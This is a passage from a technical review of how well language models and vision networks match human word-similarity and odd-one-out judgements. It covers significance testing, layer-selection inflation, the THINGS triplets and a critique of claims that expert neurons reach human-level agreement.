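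A bootstrap over pairs wrongly treats pairs that share a word as independent. The problem is mild in SimLex-999, where a word appears in two pairs on average. In Iaia and colleagues' study, each noun is in 39 of the 780 pairs, so one poorly represented noun can distort 5% of the data. They report correlations as low as 0.08 as significant, which is roughly the threshold for 780 independent pairs. Because the pairs are made from only 40 nouns, the weakest of these results are doubtful.

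*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the stimulus-label randomization test, which avoids this problem. The researcher shuffles the names of the nouns in one of the two tables of distances, so that all 39 distances for a noun move together, and recomputes the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how high the correlation gets by chance. For a confidence interval, the researcher can resample whole nouns instead of pairs.

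Another option is to resample the raters and leave the pairs alone, but this answers a different question. It shows how much the correlation would vary with other people judging the same concepts. If the consensus scores for n pairs have a given reliability, noise from the raters shifts a model's correlation by roughly

√((1 − reliability) / n).

By the reliability formulas given earlier, the choice of raters moves the correlation by about 0.01 on WordSim-353 and 0.004 on SimLex-999. The choice of pairs therefore matters about four times as much on WordSim-353 and eight times as much on SimLex-999. An error bar based only on raters is far too short for a claim about concepts in general.

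The toolbox's default test of whether two sets of distances are related is run across participants and requires at least 12. It supports conclusions about new people but not new concepts. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) extends cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, to guard against overfitting to either the participants or the items.

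### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Batchkarov and colleagues mention a method called Swivel, whose scores differed from word2vec's by less than 0.02 on WordSim-353, SimLex-999 and MEN. They suspect these differences are not statistically significant. But the standard deviations in their table are for one model at a time, so they can't show whether the differences are significant. If two models do badly on the same pairs, a list that happens to include many of those pairs lowers both scores, so the difference between the scores varies less from list to list than either score does.

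A test for this situation must allow for how closely the models agree with each other. Iaia and colleagues used one, Williams' test, to compare correlations before and after ablation. Let r₁ and r₂ be the models' correlations with the human scores, r₁₂ the correlation between the models, and m the average of r₁ and r₂. Then

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √( (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³) ),

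where D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. With hundreds of pairs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Hill and colleagues compared two versions of word2vec, which scored 0.446 and 0.414 on the 999 pairs of SimLex-999. The difference is significant if the two models' own scores correlate at 0.9 (t = 2.5), but could easily be chance if they correlate at only 0.5 (t = 1.2). The formula for t is only approximate for Spearman correlations, and it treats pairs as independent.

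Rastogi, Van Durme and Arora, in *Multiview LSA*, calculated the smallest difference that can be significant if the two models' scores correlate at 0.9 or less. It is 0.013 for MEN, 0.023 for SimLex-999, 0.039 for WordSim-353 and 0.138 for Miller and Charles's pairs. A difference of just under 0.02 could therefore be significant on MEN, but on the other two datasets only if Swivel and word2vec ranked the pairs almost identically.

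Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, complain that researchers consistently left out such tests.

### Choosing the best result

Faruqui and colleagues also point out that word-similarity datasets don't come divided into one part for tuning and another for testing, so researchers who adjust their vectors to raise their score are tuning them on the test data. Hill and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tried word2vec vectors of five lengths and kept the length that scored best on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999.

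A language model has many layers to choose from, and reporting only the best one can inflate the correlation. Suppose a model has 32 layers, each of which would correlate at 0.40 with human ratings on an unlimited list of pairs, and that using 999 pairs gives each correlation a standard error of 0.03. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would score 0.46 on average. But neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated. If the errors correlated at 0.9, the best layer would average about 0.42.

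The inflation grows with the number of options and the size of the sampling error. A method that picks out neurons may also need a threshold, and trying ten thresholds in each of 32 layers gives 320 candidates. If their errors were independent, the best candidate would score about 0.49. On Miller and Charles's 30 pairs, the best of 32 sets of random vectors would average nearly 0.4.

Faruqui and colleagues describe two remedies from earlier work. Researchers can make their choices on one dataset and report results on others, or split each dataset into a tuning part and a test part. The first works poorly if the datasets measure different things, because the layer that does best on MEN may be the best for relatedness rather than similarity. The second leaves few pairs in each part, since the ten datasets Faruqui and colleagues list contain only about 781 pairs on average. The two parts should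 also share as few words as possible, or a quirk in one word's vector could affect both.

### Ratings in the training data

SimLex-999 is a public text file that lists each word pair with its score, so a language model may have seen the scores in training. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* (Trott, 2024) examines how well language models capture human judgements of this kind. But close agreement with published ratings doesn't by itself show whether a model computed the similarity of the words or reproduced memorised scores.

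The evidence that memorised ratings raise these correlations is mostly circumstantial. Public rating files make memorisation possible but don't show that it happened or that it affected the result. The risk is greatest when researchers get ratings by asking a chatbot. It is smaller for cosines between hidden states, since a model can memorise "9.8" for vanish and disappear without having similar vectors for the two words.

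To test directly for memorisation, researchers could collect new ratings for new pairs, using the same instructions and method of choosing pairs, and score the model before publishing the ratings. With 999 pairs in each list, sampling error alone gives the difference between the two correlations a standard deviation of about 0.04, so only a larger drop on the new list would suggest memorisation.

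### The 2016 critiques and a redesigned test

Some critics doubt that there is a single correct similarity score. Batchkarov and colleagues argue that similarity depends on the purpose. "Good acting" and "cluttered set" express opposite opinions of a play, but they are very similar for a program that looks for news about theatre. Faruqui and colleagues add that a score for two isolated words ignores the fact that a word can have several meanings. WordSim-353 gives "bank" and "money" 8.5 out of 10, so a model that represents "bank" as a riverbank would score worse.

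Faruqui and colleagues also cite studies that found no strong correlation between how well vectors score on word similarity and how useful they are in tasks such as parsing and sentiment analysis. They recommend testing vectors on the task they will be used for. This is good advice for choosing word vectors for a product, but it is less relevant to learning whether a model's internal units correspond to human concepts, since the units could do so without being useful for parsing.

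Avraham and Goldberg (2016), in *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation by Redesigning Annotation Task*, accept word similarity as a goal but identify four problems with how datasets measure it.

- Raters give numbers, although similarity is relative and rating scales are open to bias.
- They rate different kinds of relation on one scale. In SimLex-999, winter and summer score almost two points more than smart and dumb, and Avraham and Goldberg see no reason why a model should reproduce that difference between two pairs of opposites.
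- Raters also have to compare unrelated topics, such as cat and pet with winter and season.
- The Spearman correlation ignores how certain each part of the human ranking is. A model loses just as much for reversing two pairs that 51% of raters put in that order as for reversing two that 90% did.

In their redesign, raters rank a few words by similarity to one target word. For "singer", they might rank musician, performer, artist and person. These all have the same relation to the target, since each names a broader category. Raters don't see words with a different relation, such as song, or random words, such as laptop. The dataset automatically places those below all the others.

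For each pair of candidate words, the dataset records the share R of raters who put the first above the second. The model earns |2R − 1| points for a pair if it agrees with the majority, and none otherwise. Its final score is the points earned divided by the points available. Avraham and Goldberg give five example comparisons for "singer".

| Comparison | R | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| person above musician | 0.1 | 0.8 |
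| artist above person | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| musician above performer | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| musician above song | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| musician above laptop | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A model that gets only the order of musician and performer wrong scores 3.4/3.6, or 0.94. A model whose only mistake is to put song above musician scores 2.6/3.6, or 0.72. These scores aren't comparable with correlations, because a model that guesses at random averages 0.5 rather than 0.

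Avraham and Goldberg built two Hebrew datasets this way, with 18 to 20 raters for each target word. In the dataset about broader categories, pairwise agreement between raters was 0.646 after they excluded the raters who agreed least with the others. A word2vec model had a conventional correlation of 0.451 and scored 0.718 under the new method. It scored 0.864 when one of the two words was random, but only 0.625 when one had the wrong kind of relation to the target. The breakdown separates the model's ability to tell similarity from relatedness, which was not far above chance, from the easier coarse sorting that inflates ordinary correlations.

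The new method has two drawbacks for anyone who wants to check a model's concepts as a whole. It doesn't test whether cat and dog are more alike than chair and sofa, and it requires someone to decide in advance which relation counts as similarity.

Later datasets addressed some of the same problems but mostly kept numerical ratings. The separate scores in *SimRelUz* are still averages of ratings from 0 to 10. *CoSimLex* (2019) deals with multiple meanings by showing each pair of words in a passage of text. Its annotators read the passage and think of two words it inspires before they see which pair to rate. Its example results give a standard deviation for each mean rating and a p-value for the change between contexts. The SimLex-999 file now includes a standard deviation for every pair, so even without Avraham and Goldberg's rankings, researchers could give less weight to the pairs on which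 raters disagreed most.

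## Odd-one-out choices in place of ratings

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that fits least well with the others. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone will pick the candelabra. That choice counts as a judgement that cat and dog are the most similar of the three possible pairs, without anyone giving a number. Iaia and colleagues collected judgements of 40 German nouns this way.

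Psychologists have used such triplets for decades, but many current comparisons with neural networks rely on one dataset, THINGS, which covers 1,854 kinds of object. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes an early version of the judgements, with 1,450,119 triplets, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw photographs of three objects and chose the least similar one. The collection had grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people by the time of *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

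### Computing a model's choice

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, used THINGS to test a large set of vision networks. They took a network's vector for each of the three photographs and computed the cosine between each pair. The network's odd one out was the photograph outside the pair with the highest cosine.

| Pair | Cosine (invented) | Item left over |
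|---|---|---|
| cat / dog | 0.71 | candelabra |
| cat / candelabra | 0.22 | dog |
| dog / candelabra | 0.19 | cat |

Here the network picks the candelabra. Its accuracy is the share of triplets on which it makes the same choice as the person.

Any similarity score can replace the cosine. In the earlier invented example of Jaccard similarity, the neuron sets for cat and dog have a similarity of 0.6, those for cat and daffodil 0.14, and those for dog and daffodil 0, so daffodil is the odd one out.

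The accuracy ignores how clear the choice was. To get a probability that a and b are the closest pair among a, b and c, researchers use

p(a, b) = exp(s_ab) / (exp(s_ab) + exp(s_ac) + exp(s_bc)),

where s is the similarity score. The cosines in the table give cat and dog a probability of only 0.45. Multiplying all three by 10 raises it to 0.99 without changing the choice, so the probabilities mean little until someone has fitted that multiplier to data.

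Some studies use an anchored version, which asks which of two items is closer to a third. Guessing is then right half the time instead of a third. An anchored answer also gives less information. Given cat, dog and candelabra, picking the candelabra as the odd one out ranks cat–dog as more similar than both other pairs, while judging that dog is closer to cat than the candelabra is ranks it above only cat–candelabra.

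### Advantages and cost

Like the comparisons behind MEN, the odd-one-out task avoids differences in how people use a rating scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that raters don't even need to be able to say how similar two things are.

The third item also provides a context, whereas people who rate the similarity of a knife and fork on a scale have to supply their own. If the third item is a chair, the knife and fork obviously belong together, but if it is a pair of scissors, people may pair the knife with the scissors. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) traces this concern to Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that similarity can't be a distance in a fixed space because people's judgements depend on context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still fit the judgements very well if the weights on the dimensions change with context.

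The main cost is the number of triplets. With n items there are

n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6

of them, so doubling the number of items produces about four times as many pairs but eight times as many triplets. Iaia and colleagues' 40 nouns form 780 pairs and 9,880 triplets. The 1,854 THINGS objects form 1.7 million pairs and 1.06 billion triplets, of which the 2019 version covered between 0.13% and 0.14%. On average, any two objects appeared together in only 2.5 of the sampled triplets, far too few to score a pair by counting how often people kept it together.

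Researchers fill the gaps by fitting an embedding. They give each object a few dozen numbers, compute the similarity of two objects from those numbers, and adjust the numbers until the probability formula above predicts the observed choices as well as possible. The fitted numbers give a similarity score for every pair, including pairs that nobody saw together. One such embedding, VICE, predicts about 64% of the choices in THINGS.

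Randomly sampled triplets also rarely test fine distinctions. If a tenth of the objects were animals, only one triplet in a thousand would consist entirely of animals. Most triplets therefore compare objects from different categories, and provide little evidence about whether a cat is more like a dog or a horse.

### Chance and the ceiling

A model that guesses at random among three items is right a third of the time, but one that always picks the same position can do better if the human answers are unevenly spread over the three positions. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), this strategy would have scored 0.39 on triplets of objects, and several small models followed it almost exactly.

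The upper limit on a model's accuracy comes from asking many people about the same triplet. Suppose 25 people judge knife, table and candelabra, and 15 pick the knife as the odd one out, 7 the table and 3 the candelabra (an invented split). A model can give only one answer, and its best choice is the knife, which matches 60% of the people. Averaging the largest share over many triplets gives the highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach. For THINGS, 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets gave an estimated ceiling of 67.22%, give or take 1.04 points.

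As with ratings, agreement between two people is lower than the ceiling. Two random people from the example would choose the same item with probability 0.6² + 0.28² + 0.12², or about 0.45, while the best possible model would match each of them with probability 0.6.

The largest share in a sample is a slight overestimate because chance variation inflates it. Even if everyone guessed, the most popular of three options would get about 43% of 25 answers on average. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), which had people choose between two sentences, therefore gives two bounds. The lower bound is how often the majority choice of nine people matches the choice of a tenth, and the upper bound is the same measure with the tenth person's own vote included in the majority.

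All this applies when a model has to predict individual choices. The ceiling is much higher if it only has to match the majority choice. *More Accurate, Less Human* puts that ceiling at 0.863 for one of its tests, which is how often the human majority choice stayed the same on a retest. Even that may be too low. If each majority had a 93% chance of reflecting the true preference, two majorities would agree about 86% of the time, but a model that always chose the true preference would match either majority 93% of the time.

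### Vision networks on THINGS

Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between how human-like a network's choices were and how well it classified photographs in ImageNet, a standard image dataset. The table shows five of their networks.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out, original vectors | Odd-one-out, transformed vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
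| SimCLR | ImageNet, without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images with text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | About three billion images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

AlexNet is a very old network and by far the worst of the five at classification. Its original vectors still came second on the odd-one-out task, where ViT-L/16 scored barely above chance.

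Size and architecture had essentially no effect. The training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, mattered more. Networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture scored 45.8% with one objective and 52.8% with another, although they classified ImageNet photographs about equally well.

For the last column, Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a matrix W that stretches and rotates a network's vectors so that its choices match people's more closely. They learned W from triplets drawn from one group of objects and tested it on triplets drawn from another, discarding triplets that mixed the two. CLIP's agreement with people's choices was 39% of the way from chance to the ceiling with its original vectors and 81% of the way with the transformed ones.

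That improvement shows that the network contains much of the information people use, and that a simple transformation can extract it. But W comes from human choices, so the higher score isn't evidence that the network's own distances are human-like. Anyone testing whether an internal feature matches human concepts should report the score without such a transformation, or at least report both scores.

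Ambiguous triplets are unlikely to explain some of the errors. Where people were almost unanimous, networks trained only on ImageNet still chose differently 10% to 30% of the time, while CLIP and ViT-G/14 made almost no errors. Networks did well on triplets about animals and food but worse on those about sport or royalty. After the transformation, ViT-G/14 and all the networks trained on images with text scored between 60% and 61.5%. The amount of training data differed widely among these networks, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the remaining gap.

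*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a later study by Du and colleagues, who had ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision make odd-one-out choices for the same 1,854 objects. Embeddings fitted to the models' choices closely matched the human embedding and had dimensions that were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related". Both models are now old, and the result concerns their answers, not their hidden states.

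### Word triplets in 32 language models

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested both hidden states and answers. They used a published dataset of anchored word triplets, in which at least 17 people had judged which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. They dropped ties, which left 2,539 triplets, and took the majority choice as the correct answer for each.

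Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 language models with up to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Seventeen had only learned to predict text, and the other 15 had also gone through instruction tuning, further training to follow requests. The researchers gave each model one word at a time and took the vector at the word's last token in every layer. After centring the vectors, they checked which of the two options had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor word. They also asked the instruction-tuned models to choose directly, with the two options in random order.

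The figure for people was 0.82. The table gives the best layer's accuracy for eight pairs of models, before and after instruction tuning, and the accuracy of the prompted answers.

| Model | Best layer, before tuning | Best layer, after tuning | Prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenELM-450M | 0.82 | 0.81 | none valid |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
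| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Three of the 32 models reached 0.82 with their hidden states: OpenELM-450M without instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. The last two were also the only models to reach 0.82 with their answers. Many others came within a few points. Scores based on people's ratings of how words relate to the senses and to bodily actions reached 0.74.

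Model size had little effect on how well the hidden states agreed with the majority, but it affected the models' answers much more. When asked to pick the odd one out, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B did no better than guessing, even though their best layers agreed with the majority on 80% of triplets. So a small model's poor answers don't show that it lacks the information.

The 0.82 is the average share of individual choices that matched the majority. As a measure of how well one rater agrees with the group, it is slightly inflated because each person's vote also counted towards the majority. "Human-level" in this study therefore means about as good as one typical person at predicting the group. A model could score higher, by an amount that depends on how opinion was divided. If the true majority shares were spread evenly between 64% and 100%, a model that always knew the majority view would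 score about 0.98. If 28% of the triplets were unanimous and the rest were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, it would score about 0.93.

Differences of one or two percentage points between models are also uncertain. With 2,539 triplets, an accuracy of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.008, and choosing each model's best layer on the same triplets used to score it raises every score a little. The best layer varied by model. In OpenELM-1.1B, accuracy rose fairly steadily through the first two thirds of the network, while Gemma2-2B had two separate peaks.

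The triplet in the study's title shows a different problem. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", while every model without instruction tuning chose "rat". People also matched "dryer" with "lint", where the models chose "dishwasher". In these cases people chose the related word and the models chose the similar one, so the models lost points for making the distinction that SimLex-999 was designed to test. Linhardt and colleagues caution that a few examples can't establish a general pattern, but the examples do show that people can still judge by relatedness when a choice question asks about meaning.

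Other triplets were very easy, such as whether "binoculars" or "university" is closer to "telescope". Like unrelated pairs in a list of ratings, they raise the accuracy of any reasonable model. The models were much worse at reflecting how divided people were. The correlation between how much people agreed on a triplet and how clearly a model preferred one option was below 0.4 in every case.

### Which model properties go with human-like choices

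In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) looked for the properties that make a model's choices resemble people's. They asked 77 open models, with 100 million to 42 billion parameters, which of two objects was more similar to a third. Each model answered 35,000 such questions about 128 of the THINGS objects. They then fitted an embedding to each model's answers, with 30 numbers per object. The human embedding came from the 4.7 million THINGS judgements.

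To compare two embeddings, they rotated, shifted and rescaled the model's points to fit the human ones as closely as possible. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain) / (total squared spread of the human points).

A perfect match scores 1, but unrelated embeddings score above 0 because the rotation can fit chance resemblances. Two random sets of 128 points, spread equally in 30 dimensions, would score about 0.17. The baseline for real embeddings is probably lower, since some dimensions matter more than others, but small scores may still partly reflect chance. Among the models whose training stages Studdiford and colleagues list, scores ranged from 0.11 for an early version of Instella 3B to 0.42 for the final version of Llama 3.1 8B.

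Instruction tuning had the largest effect. In a regression that included all the properties, it was associated with an R² about 0.13 higher. Wider layers and the ability to process longer texts also helped. The number of parameters on its own correlated with R² at 0.45, but it had no significant effect once the regression accounted for the other properties. Training on images made no difference when considered alone and was associated with slightly lower scores in the regression, though the study included few such models. The paper's abstract also lists the size of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw on other tokens) among the strongest predictors, but it was not significant in the regression.

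The main results also held for 213 emotion words, so they don't depend on concrete objects. However, these results are correlations across models that differ in many ways. For a few models, Studdiford and colleagues could compare successive stages of training, and the gains were uneven. OLMo 13B rose from 0.30 to 0.41 over three further stages, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.36 to 0.30 after the first stage before recovering.

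Because the models had to answer questions, instruction tuning may have improved their answers more than their internal representations. Linhardt and colleagues found that instruction tuning also raised the accuracy of hidden states in the Qwen and Minitron models, by 0.11 to 0.19, but hardly changed it in the OpenELM models. However, the tuned models received each word inside a chat format, while the untuned models received it alone. Bare words are a poor input for some models, so the added text could account for part of the gain.

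High general ability doesn't guarantee a close match either. Some open models with much lower benchmark scores had a higher R² than GPT-5.4, and fastText's static word vectors also did notably well.

### Comparing triplet results with ratings

If a model matches people on both ratings and triplets, the match is unlikely to come from how people use a rating scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide some evidence that results carry over between tasks. Their main findings also held on two datasets in which people arranged photographs on a screen by similarity, and the matrix W they learned from triplets improved the match with those arrangements too.

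Results from triplet choices may carry over to ratings less well for language models than for people. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared different ways of estimating how the same 30 items relate to one another, including lists of features and triplet choices. The estimates were consistent for people but not for the models. A model's success with triplets therefore can't replace a test with ratings.

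Triplets also miss some of what a correlation with ratings measures, because a triplet only compares pairs that share an item. It can compare cat–dog with cat–chair, but not cat–horse with chair–sofa. Suppose a model scores animal pairs between 0.7 and 0.9, furniture pairs between 0.4 and 0.6, and mixed pairs below 0.3, and orders the pairs correctly within each of the first two groups. The model gets every triplet right, but it ranks cat–horse above chair–sofa, which lowers its correlation if people rate chair and sofa as more alike.

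The THINGS ceiling of 67% is not comparable to the pairwise agreement of 0.67 for SimLex-999. The ceiling is the highest accuracy a model can reach, while the agreement is a correlation between two people's ratings, which a good model should exceed. THINGS also consists of photographs of concrete objects, so it can't be used to confirm a result about verbs or abstract nouns.

Existing word-pair ratings are hard to compare with odd-one-out choices. Predicting the odd one out from ratings requires scores for all three pairs in a triplet, and a word in SimLex-999 appears in only two pairs on average, so few triplets are complete. A direct comparison would need both kinds of judgement for the same words. Crowd workers could provide both for a list as short as Iaia and colleagues' 40 nouns.

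## Expert neurons and the claim of human-level agreement

Fedzechkina and colleagues looked at individual neurons, whereas most of the comparisons so far used whole vectors or a model's answers. They searched for the neurons that respond when a text is about a given concept, and counted two concepts as similar if many of the same neurons respond to both. This measure produced the correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings in MEN.

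### How the search works

Fedzechkina and colleagues first had a chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write sentences about each concept, half prompted by a request for facts and half by a request for very short stories. Each request included the word's WordNet definition and an instruction not to mention particular kinds of the thing. For "cat", the positive set consists of 400 of the sentences about cats, and the negative set consists of 1,000 sentences about the other concepts.

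The language model under study then processes all 1,400 sentences, and the researchers test each neuron separately as a cat detector. They sort the sentences by how strongly the neuron responded. If it is a good detector, the cat sentences come first. The score is the average precision (AP), which is the area under a curve of precision against recall. One usually computes it as

AP = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + n/rₙ) / n,

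where n is the number of cat sentences and rₖ is the position of the k-th cat sentence in the sorted list. Each fraction is the share of cat sentences among all sentences down to that position.

Suppose there are only seven sentences, two of them about cats. A neuron that ranks the cat sentences first and fourth scores (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75, and one that ranks them second and fifth scores (1/2 + 2/5)/2 = 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first is an expert neuron for cats.

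Fedzechkina and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. They describe 0.5 as the line between neurons that are positively and negatively associated with a concept, but for average precision the line is lower. If a neuron is unrelated to cats, the 400 cat sentences are spread evenly through its ranked list, so about 400 in every 1,400 sentences are about cats at any depth, and its score is about 0.29. A neuron that scores 0.4 therefore responds more to cats than to other things, but doesn't count as an expert even at the lowest threshold.

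Even so, a threshold of 0.5 lets in neurons that are not specific to cats. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to every cat sentence and to a share q of the other sentences, and more weakly to the rest. Its average precision is about 400 / (400 + 1,000q).

| Share of other sentences that the neuron responds to equally strongly | Average precision for "cat" |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.89 |
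| 10% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| All | 0.29 |

If 5% of the concepts were animals, a neuron that responded equally to all animals would score 0.89 for cat, dog and horse alike. A neuron that responded to cats and to 40% of everything else would still barely qualify. So the expert set for "cat" can include neurons for animals, living things or things found at home, and calling them all cat neurons would be misleading.

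The researchers measure how similar two concepts are by computing the Jaccard similarity of their expert sets. Neurons that respond only to cats can't be in the set for dog, so any overlap has to come from broader neurons. Two concepts with many properties in common should share more of them.

### What the preprint found

For the main experiments in their February 2025 preprint, Fedzechkina and colleagues used three Pythia models, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all sizes on the same text in the same order and released copies saved at many stages of training. The models were already old and weak by 2025. The table gives the Spearman correlation between neuron overlap and the human scores for MEN's 1,000 test pairs, at a threshold of 0.5, beside each model's average accuracy on eight standard benchmarks.

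| Model | Correlation with MEN | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70m | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Pythia 1b | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 12b | 0.79 | 0.32 |

All three correlations are high given how badly the models do on benchmarks. Fedzechkina and colleagues acknowledge that the task may be too simple to distinguish between the models.

The correlation was highest at 0.5, the lowest threshold tried. Chance is about 0.29, so an even lower threshold might have done as well or better. Raising the threshold hurt the small model most, because few of its neurons passed and many pairs of concepts then had no experts in common and tied at zero. The exact threshold may not matter much, because the correlations were very similar when the researchers skipped it and took the cosine between two concepts' full lists of AP scores.

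They also checked whether the search finds the same neurons when it uses different sentences. In a pilot study with an older model, GPT-2, they took the words from 50 MEN pairs and ran the search eight times for each word, each time with a new random sample from a pool of 7,000 sentences. Expert sets for the same concept had an overlap of about 0.8, so two sets of 100 neurons would share about 89. Larger positive sets raised the overlap, but only slightly beyond 300 sentences, so the researchers settled on 400.

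The pilot used three chat models to write the sentences, and the overlap was similar whichever one wrote them. But the eight samples in each comparison came from the same model, so an overlap of 0.8 shows that the search is stable across samples of one model's writing. It doesn't show that sentences by GPT-4 and by Mistral would pick out the same neurons. The abstract of *ExpertLens*, the version published in 2026, does claim that the representations Fedzechkina and colleagues found are stable across models and datasets.

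The match with human judgements appeared early in training. The correlation was not significant in any of the three models after one training step, but it was significant at every later checkpoint the researchers tested, starting with step 512. They put the emergence of these semantic relationships at around step 4,000 of 143,000. Each concept's expert neurons were still changing considerably at that point, and before step 36,000 those at one checkpoint had little overlap with those at the next.

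Most of the experts were in the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, rather than in the attention parts, which bring in information from other tokens. The number of experts in the feed-forward parts generally grew with depth, but experts with scores above 0.9 were more common in earlier layers. Some of these may simply detect the word "cat", which appears in nearly every positive sentence and few negative ones.

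### What a correlation of 0.79 matches

Fedzechkina and colleagues concluded in the preprint that expert neurons "approach the levels of alignment between humans". Later in 2025, in the abstract of a NeurIPS workshop version, they used the phrase "matching inter-human alignment levels" instead, and they kept it in the published abstract. They don't specify in either abstract which human figure the method matches.

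The preprint gives 0.84 as the agreement between humans but doesn't explain how it was measured. Bruni and colleagues reported the same number for agreement between the average ratings of two of MEN's authors and the crowd's scores. If that is the source, it is one of four figures for human agreement on MEN that could be compared with the model's 0.79.

| Human figure for MEN | Value | Pythia 12b, at 0.79 |
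|---|---|---|
| One author against the other | 0.68 | Higher, but the comparison is unfair |
| One author against the crowd (calculated) | 0.77 | Slightly higher |
| Average of two authors against the crowd | 0.84 | Lower |
| Noise ceiling (calculated) | about 0.98 | Much lower |

The comparison with 0.68 is unfair because the model was scored against the crowd's combined judgements. If it were scored against one author at a time, it would probably average about 0.63, a little below 0.68, assuming its errors are unrelated to how each author differs from the crowd. The two authors had the advantage of doing the same rating task.

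The 0.77 is the closest parallel to the model's score. By this standard the claim of a match is fair, including for the 1-billion-parameter model. So the overlap between expert neurons predicts the crowd's ranking about as well as one careful person does.

The preprint's results fall short of 0.84. With 1,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.014, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.76 to 0.82. The interval would be somewhat wider if it accounted for pairs that share a word. By the same formulas that produced the 0.77, the 70-million-parameter model is equivalent to 0.6 of a rater like the two authors, the 1-billion model to 1.0 and the 12-billion model to 1.2. A model would have to be equivalent to two such raters to match 0.84.

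Expert neuron overlap leaves roughly a third of the reliable variation between word pairs in MEN unexplained. This estimate adjusts for the noise ceiling by squaring the correlation of 0.79 and dividing by MEN's reliability of about 0.96, which gives 0.65 as the share explained.

In each of these comparisons, the agreement between people and the model is on relatedness. Fedzechkina and colleagues call the MEN scores similarity judgements, but MEN's annotators were asked to judge relatedness. Agreement with SimLex-999 scores would be much better evidence that expert neurons capture similarity.

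### The comparison with word embeddings

Fedzechkina and colleagues contrast the 0.79 with the result for word embeddings, which reached at most 0.25. The preprint's title, *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, is based on this difference. For the embedding comparison, they took the vector for each single word from the last layer of the same Pythia models and computed cosines between them.

The low figure probably reflects this procedure more than the information in the vectors. The last layer and bare words are both poor defaults, and the preprint doesn't mention centring the vectors.

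A score of 0.25 is low for MEN, where static word vectors from the 2010s (word2vec, GloVe and fastText) reached about 0.70 to 0.81. Bruni and colleagues' own model had reached 0.78 by 2014. So expert neurons in a 12-billion-parameter network do about as well as much older and simpler methods, and they far outperform only a poor use of the network's own vectors.

The two methods also received different inputs. The expert search used 400 sentences per concept, written from a dictionary definition, while the embedding was computed from the word alone. Fedzechkina and colleagues expected expert neurons to do better because the search can distinguish a word's senses, such as apple the fruit and Apple the company. But the definition had already specified the sense for the expert search, and the embeddings were made without one.

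A fairer test would give both methods the same sentences. One could average the hidden states over the 400 sentences, centre the averages, and choose the layer on MEN's other 2,000 pairs before scoring the test pairs. If the cosines were still well below 0.79, that would be a good reason to prefer neurons. The workshop and published abstracts report that the method also significantly outperforms sentence embeddings, which is a more demanding comparison, especially if the embeddings came from the same sentences. The published abstract says it also outperforms the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that represent a hidden state as a few active units.

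### Do the neurons form a hierarchy?

A correlation over pairs can't show whether a model represents "dog" as a kind of animal or just as something connected with animals. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested this with ten domains, each with one broad concept and four narrower ones, such as animal with cat, dog, cheetah and horse. They found the neurons that are experts for all four narrow concepts and computed what percentage are also experts for the broad one.

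The paper compared its results with two baselines. The first paired each broad concept with four narrow ones chosen at random, for example animal with jacket, liver, doctor and red. The second paired it with a real group from a random domain, for example animal with sock, shirt, jeans and jacket. The table gives the percentages for Pythia 12b at the end of training.

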